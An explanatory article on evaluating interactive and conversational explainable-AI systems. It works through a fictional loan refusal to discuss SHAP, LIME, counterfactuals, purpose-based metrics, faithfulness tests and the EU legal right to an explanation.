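# How to Evaluate Explanations in Interactive Explainable AI Systems

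## What is an interactive explanation, and which parts of it can be evaluated?

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the field that develops ways of showing people why an AI model gave a particular output. The need comes mostly from machine learning, where a model that learns its rule from thousands of past cases may combine so many variables that neither its developers nor the people it affects can understand the rule. In this field, an explanation is a piece of information about the model that is simple enough for a person to understand, such as a list of the factors that most influenced the output, or a change to the input that would have altered it.

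An interactive explanation is one whose content depends on what the user selects, changes or asks. Many explanations are instead static, such as a chart or text that the user can neither question nor change. An interactive explanation is conversational if it takes the form of a dialogue, with questions that the user types or picks from a menu. Most explanations were still static when *On Selective, Mutable and Dialogic XAI* (Bertrand, Viard and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 48 user studies of interactive ones. *Explanations as Dialogues* (2026) makes much the same criticism, at a time when chat is becoming the main way many people encounter AI.

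An interactive explanation is harder to evaluate than a static one because it has more parts, two users may never see the same content, and the criteria for success depend on the explanation's purpose.

### A loan model and the ways to explain it

Suppose a bank uses a model to decide on personal loans. The model takes in an applicant's income, existing debts, years in the current job and credit history, and it returns an estimated probability that the applicant will repay. The bank approves anyone above 0.60. Anna, who earns £30,000, gets 0.42, and the bank refuses her. Its website has an assistant that answers questions about the decision. (Anna and her figures are fictional.)

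The assistant needs an explanation method, a procedure that computes facts about the model. Four kinds are common.

Feature importance gives each input, or "feature", a number for how much it contributed to a prediction. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, which starts from the model's average prediction and divides the difference between that average and the current prediction among the features. If the average is 0.65, Anna's 0.42 might break down into −0.15 for income, −0.12 for debts and +0.04 for years in the job. The effect of adding one feature can depend on which others have already been added, so SHAP averages the effect over every possible order. LIME, introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), generates altered copies of Anna's application, runs each through the model, and fits a simple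 weighted sum to the results, giving the most weight to the copies most like hers. Formally, it picks the simple model g that minimises L(f, g, π) + Ω(g), where L measures how badly g mimics the real model f in the neighbourhood defined by π, and Ω penalises complexity.

A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input that would have produced a different output. In the standard example, from Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell's *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017), an applicant with an income of £30,000 is refused a loan but would have got it with £45,000. They define a counterfactual as keeping all other variables constant, and the ideal one as changing as little as possible. They add that the smallest change is not always the most helpful, since some things about a person cannot change, and that several different counterfactuals may be more helpful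 than one.

With a what-if query, also called a ceteris paribus ("other things being equal") query, the user chooses the change and the method reruns the model. Anna sets her income to £40,000, leaves the rest alone, and sees 0.55. A partial dependence plot varies a feature across its whole range, but averages out the effects of the others. *Explanation User Interfaces* (Cappuccio, Esposito and colleagues, 2025) describes a variant, individual conditional expectation, that draws a separate line for each case. This matters to Anna because her own line may rise steeply where the average is nearly flat.

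An anchor is an if-then rule whose conditions are enough to fix a prediction. For Anna, the rule might be that the model refuses if income is below £35,000 and debts exceed £10,000, whatever the other inputs. *Nothing Else Matters* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) proposed judging such a rule by its precision (how often the same decision follows when the conditions hold) and its coverage (how many cases the rule applies to). Improving one tends to reduce the other. A rule so specific that it fits only Anna has perfect precision but is useless because it covers no other cases.

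These methods are not interchangeable. Learning that income contributed −0.15 does not tell Anna what income would have been enough. Liao, Gruen and Miller (2020), in *Questioning the AI*, therefore sorted explanation methods by the question each can answer, and Liao, Pribić and colleagues (2021), in *Question-Driven Design Process for Explainable AI User Experiences*, turned the result into a guide for designers. Applied to the loan, the five types of question that concern a single decision look like this:

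| Question type | As Anna might put it | Methods that can answer it |
|---|---|---|
| Why | Why did the model refuse me? | Feature importance, anchors |
| Why not | Why did I not get an approval? | Counterfactuals |
| What if | What if I earned £40,000? | What-if queries, partial dependence |
| How to be that | What is the least I would have to change to get a yes? | Counterfactuals |
| How to still be this | Which changes would make no difference? | Anchors |

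Four further types of question concern the system as a whole: how the model works in general, what data it learned from, what its output means, and how well it performs. A bank's auditor would probably start with these. Liao, Gruen and Miller interviewed 20 designers and collected 170 questions that users ask of AI products, but 46 of the questions fell outside the nine types. They set aside 22 of these as too particular to generalise and used the other 24 to extend the list.

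### From a fixed report to a free-text chat

The same explanation method can be presented through very different interfaces. The bank could send Anna a static report, such as a letter with her SHAP chart. It could also give her a dashboard with tabs and sliders, a chat in which she picks from a menu of questions, or a chat in which a language model handles whatever she types.

A dashboard makes all its explanations available, but users have to know where to find them. *Explaining Machine Learning Models with Interactive Natural Language Conversations Using TalkToModel* (Slack, Krishna and colleagues, 2022) compared a dashboard with TalkToModel, the paper's own free-text system, on a model that predicts diabetes. To find the most important features for one patient, dashboard users had to open the right tab, select the local explanation for the right case and then rank the features. Healthcare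 workers made 47.4% of their dashboard mistakes on two questions of this kind.

With a menu, users don't have to work out where to look, but they can ask only the questions the designer thought of. *May I Ask a Follow-up Question?* (2023) raises this objection to earlier conversational systems in general, which generated their dialogue from templates and handled only a few predefined user intentions. With free text, Anna can type any question, but the system may not be able to answer it. In TalkToModel, a language model translates the question into a command in a small query language, an engine runs the command, and templates supply the wording of the reply. Other systems also use a language model to write the reply. *Conversational Explanations* (2025) presents one that holds free-form conversations about static explanations. Replies written by a language model are less stiff than templates,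 but unlike templates, they can include made-up facts about Anna's application.

Every chat-based explanation system needs a conversational layer, which interprets the user's question, calls an explanation method and writes the reply.

Bertrand and colleagues classify interactive techniques as selective, mutable or dialogic, according to the role each technique plays in the user's thinking rather than its interface. In the loan example, Anna's use of the assistant is selective when she picks which factors to look at, mutable when she changes her income and watches the result, and dialogic when she asks a question and follows it up. A single assistant can support all three, so readers learn little about what a study tested from the word "interactive" alone.

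Part of the case for full dialogue comes from social science. Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed more than 250 publications on how people explain things to each other. He concluded that people ask why one thing happened instead of another, and that they expect one or two causes rather than the complete set. They also fit an explanation to what they think the listener already believes. Miller draws on the psychologist Denis Hilton, who describes explaining as a conversation that closes a gap in someone's knowledge, so an explanation has to be relevant to the question and leave out what the listener already knows. A bank that sends Anna a static report has no way to learn whether she wonders why she was refused instead of offered a smaller loan, or why her colleague was approved and she was not.

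Practitioners also ask for dialogue. In *Rethinking Explainability as a Dialogue*, Lakkaraju, Slack and colleagues (2022) interviewed 14 doctors and 12 policy researchers who worked with models of financial decisions such as loan approvals. Twenty-four of the 26 brought up interactive dialogue before the interviewers did. This is good evidence that practitioners want dialogue, but weak evidence that it helps them, since they were describing a system they wished for. They were also quite unlike Anna, because all 26 already used tools such as LIME and SHAP at work.

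A case from Liao, Pribić and colleagues is perhaps more telling because it records what a clinician wanted to know. When asked about a planned system for predicting hospital emergencies, she came up with twelve questions. She first asked why a patient was at risk, then what she could do about it, and, after a further prompt, about the algorithm and its training data, a sequence that no single static explanation covers.

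### Four parts that can fail separately

According to *Why do explanations fail?* (Bove, Laugel and colleagues, 2024), a successful explanation depends on an accurate model, a method that explains the model faithfully and in a way that meets the user's needs, and a user who understands the explanation and uses it properly. A conversational system adds a fourth part, the conversational layer, and any of the four can fail while the others work.

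**The model** can be wrong even when its explanation is correct. Suppose Anna would have repaid the loan, but the model overrates her risk because it learned from bank records that lump student loans together with ordinary debts. SHAP correctly assigns −0.12 to debts, the assistant passes this on, and Anna understands it, but the decision is still wrong. The bank can test for such errors by comparing predictions with what borrowers later did, but only for people it lent to.

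Bove and colleagues count such a case as an explanation failure, since a clear reason may lead the user to accept a bad output. That judgment seems hasty. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro and colleagues applied LIME to a classifier that distinguished posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy on unseen test data. The explanation showed that the classifier relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either topic. An auditor would call that explanation a success because it exposed a fault in the model.

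**The explanation method.** LIME can give a poor explanation even when the model is right about Anna. Suppose debts affect the model's output only above a sharp threshold, and Anna's debts are close to it. LIME fits a straight-line rule across the threshold, so the weight it reports for debts doesn't describe the model's behavior on either side. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that when a model is highly non-linear even near the case being explained, there may be no faithful explanation of this form. LIME also relies on random samples, so Anna may get a different list if she asks twice.

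*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) proves that an anchor with less than perfect precision is "fully uninformative" about decision trees of unlimited depth, because such a tree can behave in any way at all and still give the anchor its stated precision. An anchor with perfect precision does identify a region where the decision is certain. The proof covers a very broad class of models, and it no longer applies if one can assume that the loan model is fairly simple.

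Here the evaluator has to check faithfulness, which is how accurately the explanation reflects what the model does. Bove and colleagues point out that LIME and SHAP start from different assumptions and can differ even when both are faithful, so disagreement between methods does not prove that either is unfaithful.

The conversational layer can introduce an error even when the explanation method works correctly. Suppose Anna, who earns £30,000, types, "What if I earned £15,000 more?" In TalkToModel's query language, the command for changing an input must specify whether to increase the value, decrease it or set it. If the language model picks "set", the method correctly computes the score for someone earning £15,000, and the assistant tells Anna that she would still be refused, even though she would have got the loan at £45,000.

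Slack and colleagues measured how often such translations were correct. On 200 questions about a German credit dataset, their best language model produced exactly the intended command 63.5% of the time, and 44.6% of the time when the command's structure was absent from its training data. Those were small models from 2022 and the figures are out of date, but the design is still relevant. The system allows only commands that fit its grammar, so a misread question tends to produce a fluent answer to a different question, when an error message would have been safer.

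The layer can also introduce errors when it turns the method's output into a reply. Suppose the method returns 0.61 for an income of £45,000, and the assistant reports this but adds that a longer credit history would also help, although no such result was computed. Here, response-to-tool faithfulness means that the reply preserves what the explanation method returned and adds nothing unsupported. A system can have this even if the method itself is unfaithful, and vice versa.

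Finally, the **user** can misread an explanation even when every earlier part of the system has worked. Suppose the assistant correctly tells Anna that she would have got the loan with an income of £45,000. She concludes that £45,000 is the bank's minimum, or that a pay rise will secure her the loan next year. Neither follows, because the counterfactual holds her other inputs constant and describes the current model, which the bank may replace. *Explanation Navigator* (2026) notes that evaluations of conversational systems mostly examine whether users understand the model better, and less often whether they have misread the explanation itself. To detect such misreadings, an evaluator has to measure tested understanding by asking Anna questions that have checkable answers.

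Researchers who measure only the end of this chain cannot tell where an error arose. If Anna wrongly predicts what the model would do with a different application, the cause may be a poor LIME fit, a misread question or her own inference. Bove and colleagues would test faithfulness first, because developers can do it without users and every later result depends on it. By the same reasoning, researchers should test the conversational layer next, before recruiting participants.

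### Three levels of evaluation

Evaluators choose which part of an explanation to test and, separately, how much to involve people in the test. *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) distinguishes three levels of human involvement.

The kind of evaluation that needs the fewest resources, which they call functionally grounded, involves no people. It uses a formal measure as a proxy for the explanation's quality. For the loan assistant, this measure could be how closely LIME's weighted sum matches the real model's output on applications similar to Anna's.

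Human-grounded evaluation has people do simplified tasks. Participants with no banking experience might see an application and an explanation, then predict the model's output or say what would have to change to get a different one. Predicting the model's output is called a simulation task. The correct answer is whatever the model outputs, even if it wrongly refuses the application. Any artificial task that replaces the real decision is called a proxy task.

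At the application-grounded level, real users do their actual work with the system. For example, loan officers decide on applications with the assistant's help, and the evaluator checks whether they catch more of the model's errors or discriminate less. Doshi-Velez and Kim want such studies to use a demanding baseline, which is how much explanations written by other people would have helped. This level gives the strongest evidence because it tests whether the system achieves its purpose, but it is slow and expensive and needs participants who have little time to spare.

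The first three parts of the loan assistant can be tested without participants by checking the model against repayments, the explanation method against the model, and the assistant's reply against the method's output. These tests don't show whether Anna understands. Doshi-Velez and Kim hold that formal measures are most appropriate once experiments with people have validated them, so a claim based on formal measures usually depends on those experiments for its credibility. They also leave open which simplified tasks preserve the essential features of the real task. For example, a person who can predict the loan model's next refusal may be bad at spotting which refusals are mistakes.

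## How does the purpose of an explanation decide what to measure?

Whether an explanation has succeeded depends on why the person wanted it. If Anna can predict the loan model's next refusal, she might avoid making a hopeless application. But that ability is of little use to an auditor who needs to know whether the refusals are fair.

Freiesleben and König (2023), in *Dear XAI Community, We Need to Talk!*, criticise researchers who propose explanation methods without saying what the methods are for. The bank can check its model against repayments, but nobody has a set of correct explanations to check against, and the field has no accepted definition of explainability from which to derive one. Freiesleben and König argue that researchers often end up advertising their own method by defining a formal property, optimising the method for it, and then scoring rival methods on the same property,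 even if those were designed for something else.

Once an explanation has a purpose, evaluators can measure how well it serves that purpose. If a bank wants its explanations to help refused applicants get a loan next time, it can count how many of them do. Evaluation doesn't always require an experiment with people. When the purpose is to estimate some quantity with the model's help, Freiesleben and König would compare the speed and accuracy of the estimate with those of other estimators.

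The argument works only for fairly specific purposes. Freiesleben and König call "understanding the model" vague and doubt that counterfactuals serve it well. They object more strongly to building trust as a purpose, since a bank can build trust by persuading Anna that a bad model is good. Gilpin, Paley and colleagues (2022), in *"Explanation" is Not a Technical Term*, add that people are easy to satisfy. They cite psychologist Ellen Langer's 1978 finding that people will accept "placebic" information, which has the grammatical form of an explanation but no real content.

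Trust can be a badly misleading measure of explanations. In *Social signals dominate clinician trust in medical AI* (Ríos-Díaz, 2026), 275 doctors and other healthcare professionals in Spain rated 16 short descriptions of clinical AI systems. Explainability had a large effect on their trust (a coefficient of 0.63), while the system's stated accuracy had a small one (0.10). The participants had not used the systems, but a hospital that judged explanations by trust ratings could easily end up rewarding an inaccurate system for seeming explainable.

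### From a purpose to a metric

Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley (2026), in *Beyond Proxy Metrics*, give the argument from purpose a mathematical form. Each purpose p has its own metric M_p, which scores an explanation ξ by how well things go after someone has used it:

M_p(ξ) = E[φ(X⁺)], where X⁺ = Interaction(X | Y, ξ)

Here X is what the explanation is meant to improve, which may be the person who receives it (H), the system (AI), or the two working as a team (HAI). Y is the other party to the interaction, if there is one, and X⁺ is the state of X afterwards. The criterion φ turns that state into a single number, such as accuracy. E is the average over person-system pairs (H, AI) drawn from a target population ρ. For the loan assistant, ρ might consist of refused applicants paired with the bank's current model.

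Kenny and colleagues define five purposes, and acknowledge that there may be more:

- **Model improvement.** An engineer uses the explanation to improve the system, and φ scores the improved system: E[φ(AI⁺)], where AI⁺ = Improve(AI | H, ξ).
- **Knowledge extraction.** The explanation teaches a person something, and φ scores how well the person then does alone: E[φ(H⁺)], where H⁺ = Teach(H | AI, ξ).
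- **Reliance calibration.** The explanation helps a person judge when to rely on the system, and φ scores the team: E[φ(HAI⁺)], where HAI⁺ = Adapt(HAI | ξ).
- **Actionable recommendation.** The explanation advises someone affected by the system's decisions: E[Follows(H | ξ) × Benefit(H, AI | ξ)]. "Follows" is 1 if the person takes the advice and 0 otherwise.
- **System engagement.** The explanation gets people to use the system more, for example by following its film recommendations: E[Engagement(H, AI | ξ)].

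Kenny and colleagues illustrate model improvement with a study in which 70 healthcare professionals edited a model's training data using one of three dashboards. Each dashboard was scored by how much the model's accuracy changed after retraining. Participants' opinions of their dashboard, and how much they felt they had learned, did not affect this score. The dashboard that combined information about the data with information about the model did best.

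The metric for actionable recommendations is useful because it accounts for both how many people follow the advice and how much they benefit. Suppose the bank tests two kinds of advice, each on 100 refused applicants. The first is to earn £15,000 more, which five applicants manage, and each gains £1,000. The second is to pay off £2,000 of debt, which 40 manage, and each gains £400. The average benefit per applicant is £50 for the first kind of advice and £160 for the second. A researcher who looked only at the benefit to those who followed the advice would have preferred the first.

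The multiplication has to be done for each person before averaging. Suppose half of the applicants would gain £800 from some advice, the other half would gain nothing, and half of all applicants follow it. Multiplying the average gain of £400 by 0.5 gives £200 per applicant. But if the half who follow the advice are the half with nothing to gain, the actual average gain is zero.

Kenny and colleagues recommend comparing several explanations, including a control condition with no explanation, and ranking them by M_p. They care more about the ranking than the raw scores, partly because they want to know whether language models could replace human participants, and those models reproduce rankings better than exact values. The control is also needed to interpret the raw scores. In one of their example studies, people learned to predict blood alcohol levels, and those who had trained with counterfactual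 explanations got 63.6% of new cases right, compared with 59.0% for the control group.

A ranking is less useful to a regulator, since the best of four explanations may still be too poor to use. The formula also leaves two choices open. One is φ. An engineer might want to make the loan model more accurate or fairer, and an explanation that helps with accuracy may do nothing for fairness. The other is whose benefit counts. Kenny and colleagues allow "Benefit" to include the interest the bank earns on a loan, so advice that leads people into expensive borrowing could score well. Naming the purpose greatly narrows the choice of measure, but someone still has to make and justify these two decisions.

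### One loan assistant, five purposes

The bank's assistant could serve at least five purposes. *Beyond Proxy Metrics* does not include contesting a decision or auditing for discrimination among the five purposes it lists, but both fit the same general pattern.

| Purpose | User | Success criterion | Concrete measure | Misleading measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debugging the model | Engineer | The engineer finds and repairs real faults | Share of deliberately planted faults found, and accuracy after the repair | The engineer's confidence in understanding the model |
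| Helping a loan officer decide | Loan officer | Better decisions than without the explanation | Correct decisions on past loans with known repayment, with and without it | How often the officer agrees with the model |
| Telling an applicant what to change | Refused applicant | The applicant makes a feasible change and gets the loan | Share of applicants who make the change and get approval on reapplying | How few inputs the counterfactual changes |
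| Letting an applicant contest a refusal | Refused applicant | The applicant challenges wrong refusals on relevant grounds | Share of planted errors that applicants find and cite, and of sound refusals that they challenge | A fall in the number of complaints |
| Auditing for discrimination | Auditor | The auditor catches models that discriminate and clears those that don't | Detection and false-alarm rates on models whose behaviour the evaluator knows | Whether ethnicity or sex appears in the list of important features |

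Most of the misleading measures are tempting because they are easy to collect, and some of them sometimes track success. An officer who approves of everything the model does will agree with it even when it is wrong. Complaints may fall because the bank has stopped making errors, or because its explanations have discouraged people from complaining. A model that isn't given ethnicity can still discriminate by relying on postcode.

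Researchers have widely used the number of inputs changed as a measure, and many methods for generating counterfactuals look for the change that affects the fewest. Kenny and colleagues object that the results often give people nothing they can act on, or fail to persuade them to try. A counterfactual that changes only Anna's income, from £30,000 to £45,000, scores better on this measure than one that combines a small pay rise with a small debt repayment, although she could probably manage only the second.

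The same explanation can also pass for one purpose and fail for another. Freiesleben and König use the example of age. Suppose the bank's model takes age into account, and Anna is 24. She would have got the loan if her income had been £45,000, and she would also have got it if she had been 35. If she wants to know what to change, the statement about age scores zero as a recommendation, because she can't follow it. If she is deciding whether to contest the refusal, that statement may be the most important thing she could learn, and the one about income would only distract her.

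Both statements are faithful, so a faithfulness check would not distinguish them. The example also shows the danger of optimising for one metric. If a bank trained its assistant to give only advice that applicants can follow, it would unintentionally remove from every conversation the facts most likely to support a discrimination complaint.

### What users ask for, and what they do

The table starts from what each user is trying to do. Researchers can also ask people what they need. In *Connecting Algorithmic Research and Usage Contexts*, Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2022) asked 35 XAI experts and 32 crowd workers with investing experience to imagine using an AI system for a particular purpose and rate the importance of 12 criteria from 1 to 5. The experts considered six purposes. The crowd workers considered all of these except improving a model, since few of them would ever have had to do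 that.

The combined ratings for five of the criteria and three of the purposes are below. "Capability assessment" means working out what a system can and cannot do, and "completeness" means covering everything the system takes into account.

| Criterion | Capability assessment | Decision support | Model auditing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | 4.10 | 4.22 | 4.66 |
| Comprehensibility | 4.24 | 4.07 | 3.60 |
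| Completeness | 3.45 | 3.34 | 4.28 |
| Communicating uncertainty | 4.24 | 4.31 | 4.06 |
| Interactivity | 3.78 | 4.06 | 3.93 |

Completeness matters much more to an auditor than to someone making a single decision, as we would expect if an explanation's purpose decides what to measure. Comprehensibility matters more to the person making the decision, because a loan officer with a queue of applicants can't spend an afternoon on a difficult explanation as an auditor can.

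Each of the 35 experts answered for one of five applications: investment, loans, hiring, medical diagnosis or predicting reoffending. Their ratings varied with the purpose but not significantly with the application. However, with only seven experts per application, the survey could easily have missed a real difference, so it is weak evidence that a bank could use criteria chosen for medicine.

For decision support, the experts ranked interactivity first of the 12 criteria, at 4.29, while the crowd workers ranked it seventh, at 3.81. The crowd workers cared more about personalisation, meaning explanations that already suit their needs. Liao and colleagues suggest that users may want a system to offer the right explanation without being asked, and that their field's enthusiasm for interaction may have influenced the experts. They also warn against relying on the exact numbers, because the samples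 were small and participants judged imagined situations.

*Investigating Context in How Clinicians Make Sense of AI* (Mingels and Penders, 2026), a reanalysis of interviews with eight clinicians and eight AI experts in the Netherlands, points to a similar gap between the people who build systems and those who use them. The clinicians wanted to know how to use and act on a system's output in their daily work, while the experts concentrated on technical characteristics and performance figures. If developers choose the measures by themselves, they are likely to choose the technical kind that come naturally to them.

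Guessing what an audience wants from its role alone is also risky. Gilpin and colleagues proposed that doctors need counterfactuals and comparisons with similar patients, and that patients need help assessing risk and deciding what to do. A clinical scenario study compared physicians with "patient proxies", people standing in for patients. According to *Doctors and Patients Differ in Explanatory Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a news report on the study, both groups valued explanations of causes and mechanisms, but the patient proxies were significantly more satisfied with counterfactuals. However, satisfaction ratings don't measure whether counterfactuals help patients make better decisions.

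Observing what people do with an explanation gives firmer evidence. *Connecting Algorithmic Research and Usage Contexts* included actionability, defined as helping the user decide on follow-up actions, among its 12 criteria. It got only middling ratings, perhaps partly because "action" covers so much. Mansi, Kim and Riedl (2026), in *Evaluating Actionability in Explainable AI*, tried to make it concrete by interviewing nine doctors and five computer science teachers. The doctors imagined choosing a drug dose with an AI system's help, and the teachers imagined placing students in courses. The researchers used the answers to compile a catalogue connecting 12 categories of information to 60 actions. Some actions take place within the system, such as opening a patient's record. Others happen outside it, such as phoning a pharmacist, or in the user's head.

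Mansi and colleagues want developers to write down which action each piece of information should lead to, and then check whether users take it. The bank might show Anna that her debts lowered her score by 0.12, expecting her to check that the bank has the right debt figure. To test this, an evaluator could give some participants an application with a wrong debt figure and count how many ask for a correction. Participants who missed the error would count as failures, even if they found the explanation clear.

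The third group of actions needs more care. When asked what they would do after learning which variables the model used, one doctor answered, "I think I would trust the application more." The catalogue lists this as an action. If a bank did the same, it could count growing trust as evidence that its explanations were actionable, and would then be using the measure that Freiesleben and König reject. Evaluators would do better to count only actions that can turn out right or wrong. The catalogue also may not match real behaviour, because the interface in the interviews was a mock-up that did not respond, so participants could only describe what they would have done.

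### The legal right to an explanation

For some decisions in the European Union, the law helps determine the purpose of an explanation. On 27 February 2025, the Court of Justice decided Case C-203/22, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet found her insufficiently creditworthy. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, entitles people in her position to "meaningful information about the logic involved", and the Court had to decide what that phrase means.

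The Court held that the company must explain the procedure and principles "actually applied" to the person's data to reach the result. The explanation must be concise, transparent, intelligible and easily accessible. Neither a complex mathematical formula nor a detailed description of every step meets this standard. The Court added that it could be enough to tell the person to what extent different personal data would have led to a different result, which is close to what a counterfactual or a what-if query provides. A company that invokes trade secrets must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the interests on both sides.

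The Court based this standard on the purpose of an explanation, which is to help people use their GDPR right to express their point of view and contest an automated decision. Someone who doesn't know the reasons for a decision can hardly use that right. The ruling implies at least two tests for an evaluator. "Actually applied" calls for faithfulness, and "intelligible" calls for some evidence that ordinary applicants understand what they read. The Court did not say how to measure either. A bank might satisfy the ruling with well-written text it has never tested on anyone, so the measure for contesting in the table above is considerably more demanding than the law.

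The age example shows a difficulty in applying the ruling. If the bank tells Anna only about changes to her income, it has described a variation in her data that would have led to a different result, but it has not given her what she needs to contest a refusal based on her age. If we take the Court's reasoning seriously, the bank should choose variations that would help her challenge the decision.

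Article 86 of the EU's AI Act also gives people a right to a clear and meaningful explanation of an AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The right applies when a company bases a decision on certain high-risk AI systems, and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. These include systems that assess individuals' creditworthiness. The article applies only where EU law doesn't already provide such a right, so Anna, whose application the bank refused automatically, would turn to the GDPR first. Article 86 matters more to an applicant whose case a loan officer decided after looking at the model's score.

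It is harder to say whether applicants can already use Article 86. The EU amended the Act in 2026, and the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, describes the law as applying in part, with full effect in 2028. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, reports that the main deadline for high-risk systems of this kind moved by 16 months, to 2 December 2027. Article 86 is outside the chapter that sets the obligations for high-risk systems, which suggests that its date might not have moved with theirs. But it depends on which systems are classified as high-risk, and the classification rules are in that chapter, so a bank would be unwise to plan around either reading. Clancy (2026), in *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act*, notes that the duty to disclose the use of chatbots to customers took effect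 for banks on schedule in August.

### Does every purpose need a faithful explanation?

If every purpose requires faithfulness, there is a good case for measuring it first and considering purposes later. Anna may spend a year working towards an income of £45,000, and if that figure was wrong, she will be refused again. The need for faithfulness is even clearer when she wants to contest the decision. Freiesleben and König distinguish an explanation, which gives the actual reasons for a decision, from a justification, which gives good reasons for it. If an assistant gave respectable financial reasons for a refusal that really depended on age, it would be giving Anna a justification, and her complaint would address the wrong reasons. The survey participants seem to have agreed, since their combined ratings for faithfulness were at least 4.10 for every purpose.

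However, some of the outcomes that M_p measures don't seem to require faithfulness. A flattering but false reason for a film recommendation may well increase engagement. Or suppose the bank highlights three random inputs on each application and presents them as the model's reasons. Loan officers might slow down to look at them and catch more of the model's mistakes. The team's performance and the metric for reliance calibration would then both go up, even though the highlights contain no information about the model.

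Freiesleben and König would probably deny that the random highlights are an explanation. They hold that what counts as an explanation is a conceptual question, and that experiments can only show which genuine explanations work well for a particular person. This seems right, so an evaluator should include a placebic control, something that looks like an explanation but has no content. If random highlights help the officers as much as real ones do, the bank has learned that its officers benefit from slowing down, and it could slow them down with a simple reminder.

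Purpose still matters when measuring faithfulness, because no simple explanation is faithful to everything a complex model does. Freiesleben and König make this point in defence of methods such as SHAP and LIME, which describe some aspects of a model and neglect others. The purpose decides which aspects the explanation has to get right. To plan her next application, Anna needs the explanation to be correct about the model's output at £45,000, but a rough ranking of the other features is enough. An auditor needs an accurate account of how the model treats many different applicants, which even a perfect account of Anna's case can't provide.

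The purpose of an explanation also affects how to combine criteria. Liao and colleagues suggest scoring an explanation method on each criterion and adding up the scores, weighted by each criterion's importance rating for a given purpose. For auditing, their ratings are 4.66 for faithfulness and 3.60 for comprehensibility. A perfectly clear but completely false explanation, scoring 1 for comprehensibility and 0 for faithfulness, would total 3.60 on these two criteria. It would rank above an explanation that scores 0.4 on both and totals 3.30, which no auditor would want. For purposes where the user acts on the explanation's description of the model, it makes more sense to set a minimum level of faithfulness and compare only the explanations that reach it.

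### When purposes conflict or change

A bank is unlikely to build five assistants, so one system will have to serve conflicting purposes. Some of the conflicts are about how much to explain, since the auditor wants a complete explanation and the applicant wants a short one. Interactive systems are well suited to this because they can hold back detail until someone asks for it. In *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, a study of an early-warning prototype for chronic heart failure, cardiovascular professionals found that none of three explanation methods met all their needs. They preferred to layer the methods, with SHAP as the default, counterfactuals on request for complicated cases, and anchors when a brief cue was enough.

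Layering doesn't resolve conflicts of interest. Anna benefits from learning what role her age played, but the bank may prefer that she doesn't ask. If evaluators average the assistant's scores across purposes, a high score for financial advice can hide that nobody manages to contest a wrong refusal. They can avoid this by reporting each purpose separately, or by deciding before the study which purposes have a minimum score that the assistant must reach.

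Conversations raise a different problem, because a user's purpose can change halfway through. Anna may begin by wanting to know what to fix, then learn that a colleague with the same income got a loan and wonder whether to complain. In *Advancing Human-Centered AI in Clinical Decision Support*, a study of HIV care, one clinician described deciding in the moment whether an explanation was needed. The clinician would have a reason to click on it if the system called a patient high-risk and the clinician disagreed, but not if the prediction matched the clinician's own feeling about the patient.

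That clinician needs an explanation only to settle a disagreement with the system. An experiment that makes every participant read an explanation for every case would mostly measure the effect of explanations when there is no disagreement. Evaluators can instead record whether participants agree with the system before seeing an explanation, let them choose whether to open one, and analyse the disagreements separately. This produces less data, since many participants will open very few explanations.

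For a conversational assistant, the evaluator also has to work out the purpose of each question, which may not be clear from the wording. "Why was I refused?" could come from someone who wants to improve her next application or from someone preparing a complaint, and the best answers differ. One solution is to assign the purposes. Participants first find out what Anna should change, then receive new information and decide whether she has grounds to contest the refusal. The evaluator can score each stage with its own measure and check whether the assistant's answers adapt. Assigning purposes makes participants easy to compare, but it doesn't show how often real applicants would think of contesting. To learn that, the bank would have to ask its own customers what they are trying to do, preferably before the assistant can influence them.

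## How do you check that the answers are true of the model?

Suppose Anna asks the loan assistant why the bank refused her, and it replies that her income counted against her most. She then types, "What if it was £45,000?" and the assistant says the model would have scored her 0.61, enough for a loan. This answer is true of the model only if four steps went right. The assistant had to work out from the earlier dialogue that "it" meant her income. It had to choose the what-if function and pass it an income of £45,000. The function had to return the model's actual output for that application, and the reply had to state that output correctly.

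Evaluators can test each step separately. To test how the assistant reads questions, they write down the correct function call in advance and check whether the assistant makes the same call. They test the function by running the model, and they test the reply by comparing it with what the function returned.

### Testing the explanation method

A what-if answer or a counterfactual is easy to check, since the evaluator can run the model on the changed application and see whether it gives the predicted result. A list of important features is harder to check because it doesn't predict any particular output. One solution is a deletion test, a type of perturbation test. The evaluator replaces the inputs that the explanation ranks highest with neutral values, reruns the model and measures how much the output changes.

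Suppose a typical applicant earns £40,000. The table shows what happens to Anna's score of 0.42 when the evaluator replaces her inputs with typical ones, one at a time.

| Input replaced | SHAP value | New score | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | −0.15 | 0.55 | +0.13 |
| Debts | −0.12 | 0.52 | +0.10 |
| Years in the job | +0.04 | 0.38 | −0.04 |
| Credit history | 0.00 | 0.42 | 0.00 |

SHAP passes this test. Income moves the score most and credit history doesn't move it at all, as the SHAP values imply. The directions are also right, because removing an input that lowered the score should raise it. The sizes differ slightly because SHAP averages a feature's effect over many orders of adding features, while the test changes one input and keeps the rest of Anna's application the same.

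The evaluator can also delete several inputs together. Suppose that replacing both income and debts, which SHAP ranks highest, raises the score to 0.68, a change of 0.26. If the effects of the other pairs add up, the average change across all six possible pairs is 0.11, so SHAP's choice is much better than a random one. If another method ranked credit history and years in the job highest, replacing those two would change the score by only 0.04.

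Deletion tests can mislead. Suppose a different model refuses anyone who has either a low income or high debts. Anna has both, so replacing only one does not change the decision, and testing one input at a time would wrongly suggest that neither matters. Replacing inputs can also create applicants who could not exist, such as a 24-year-old with 20 years in the job. The model's output for such a person is weak evidence of how it treats real applicants.

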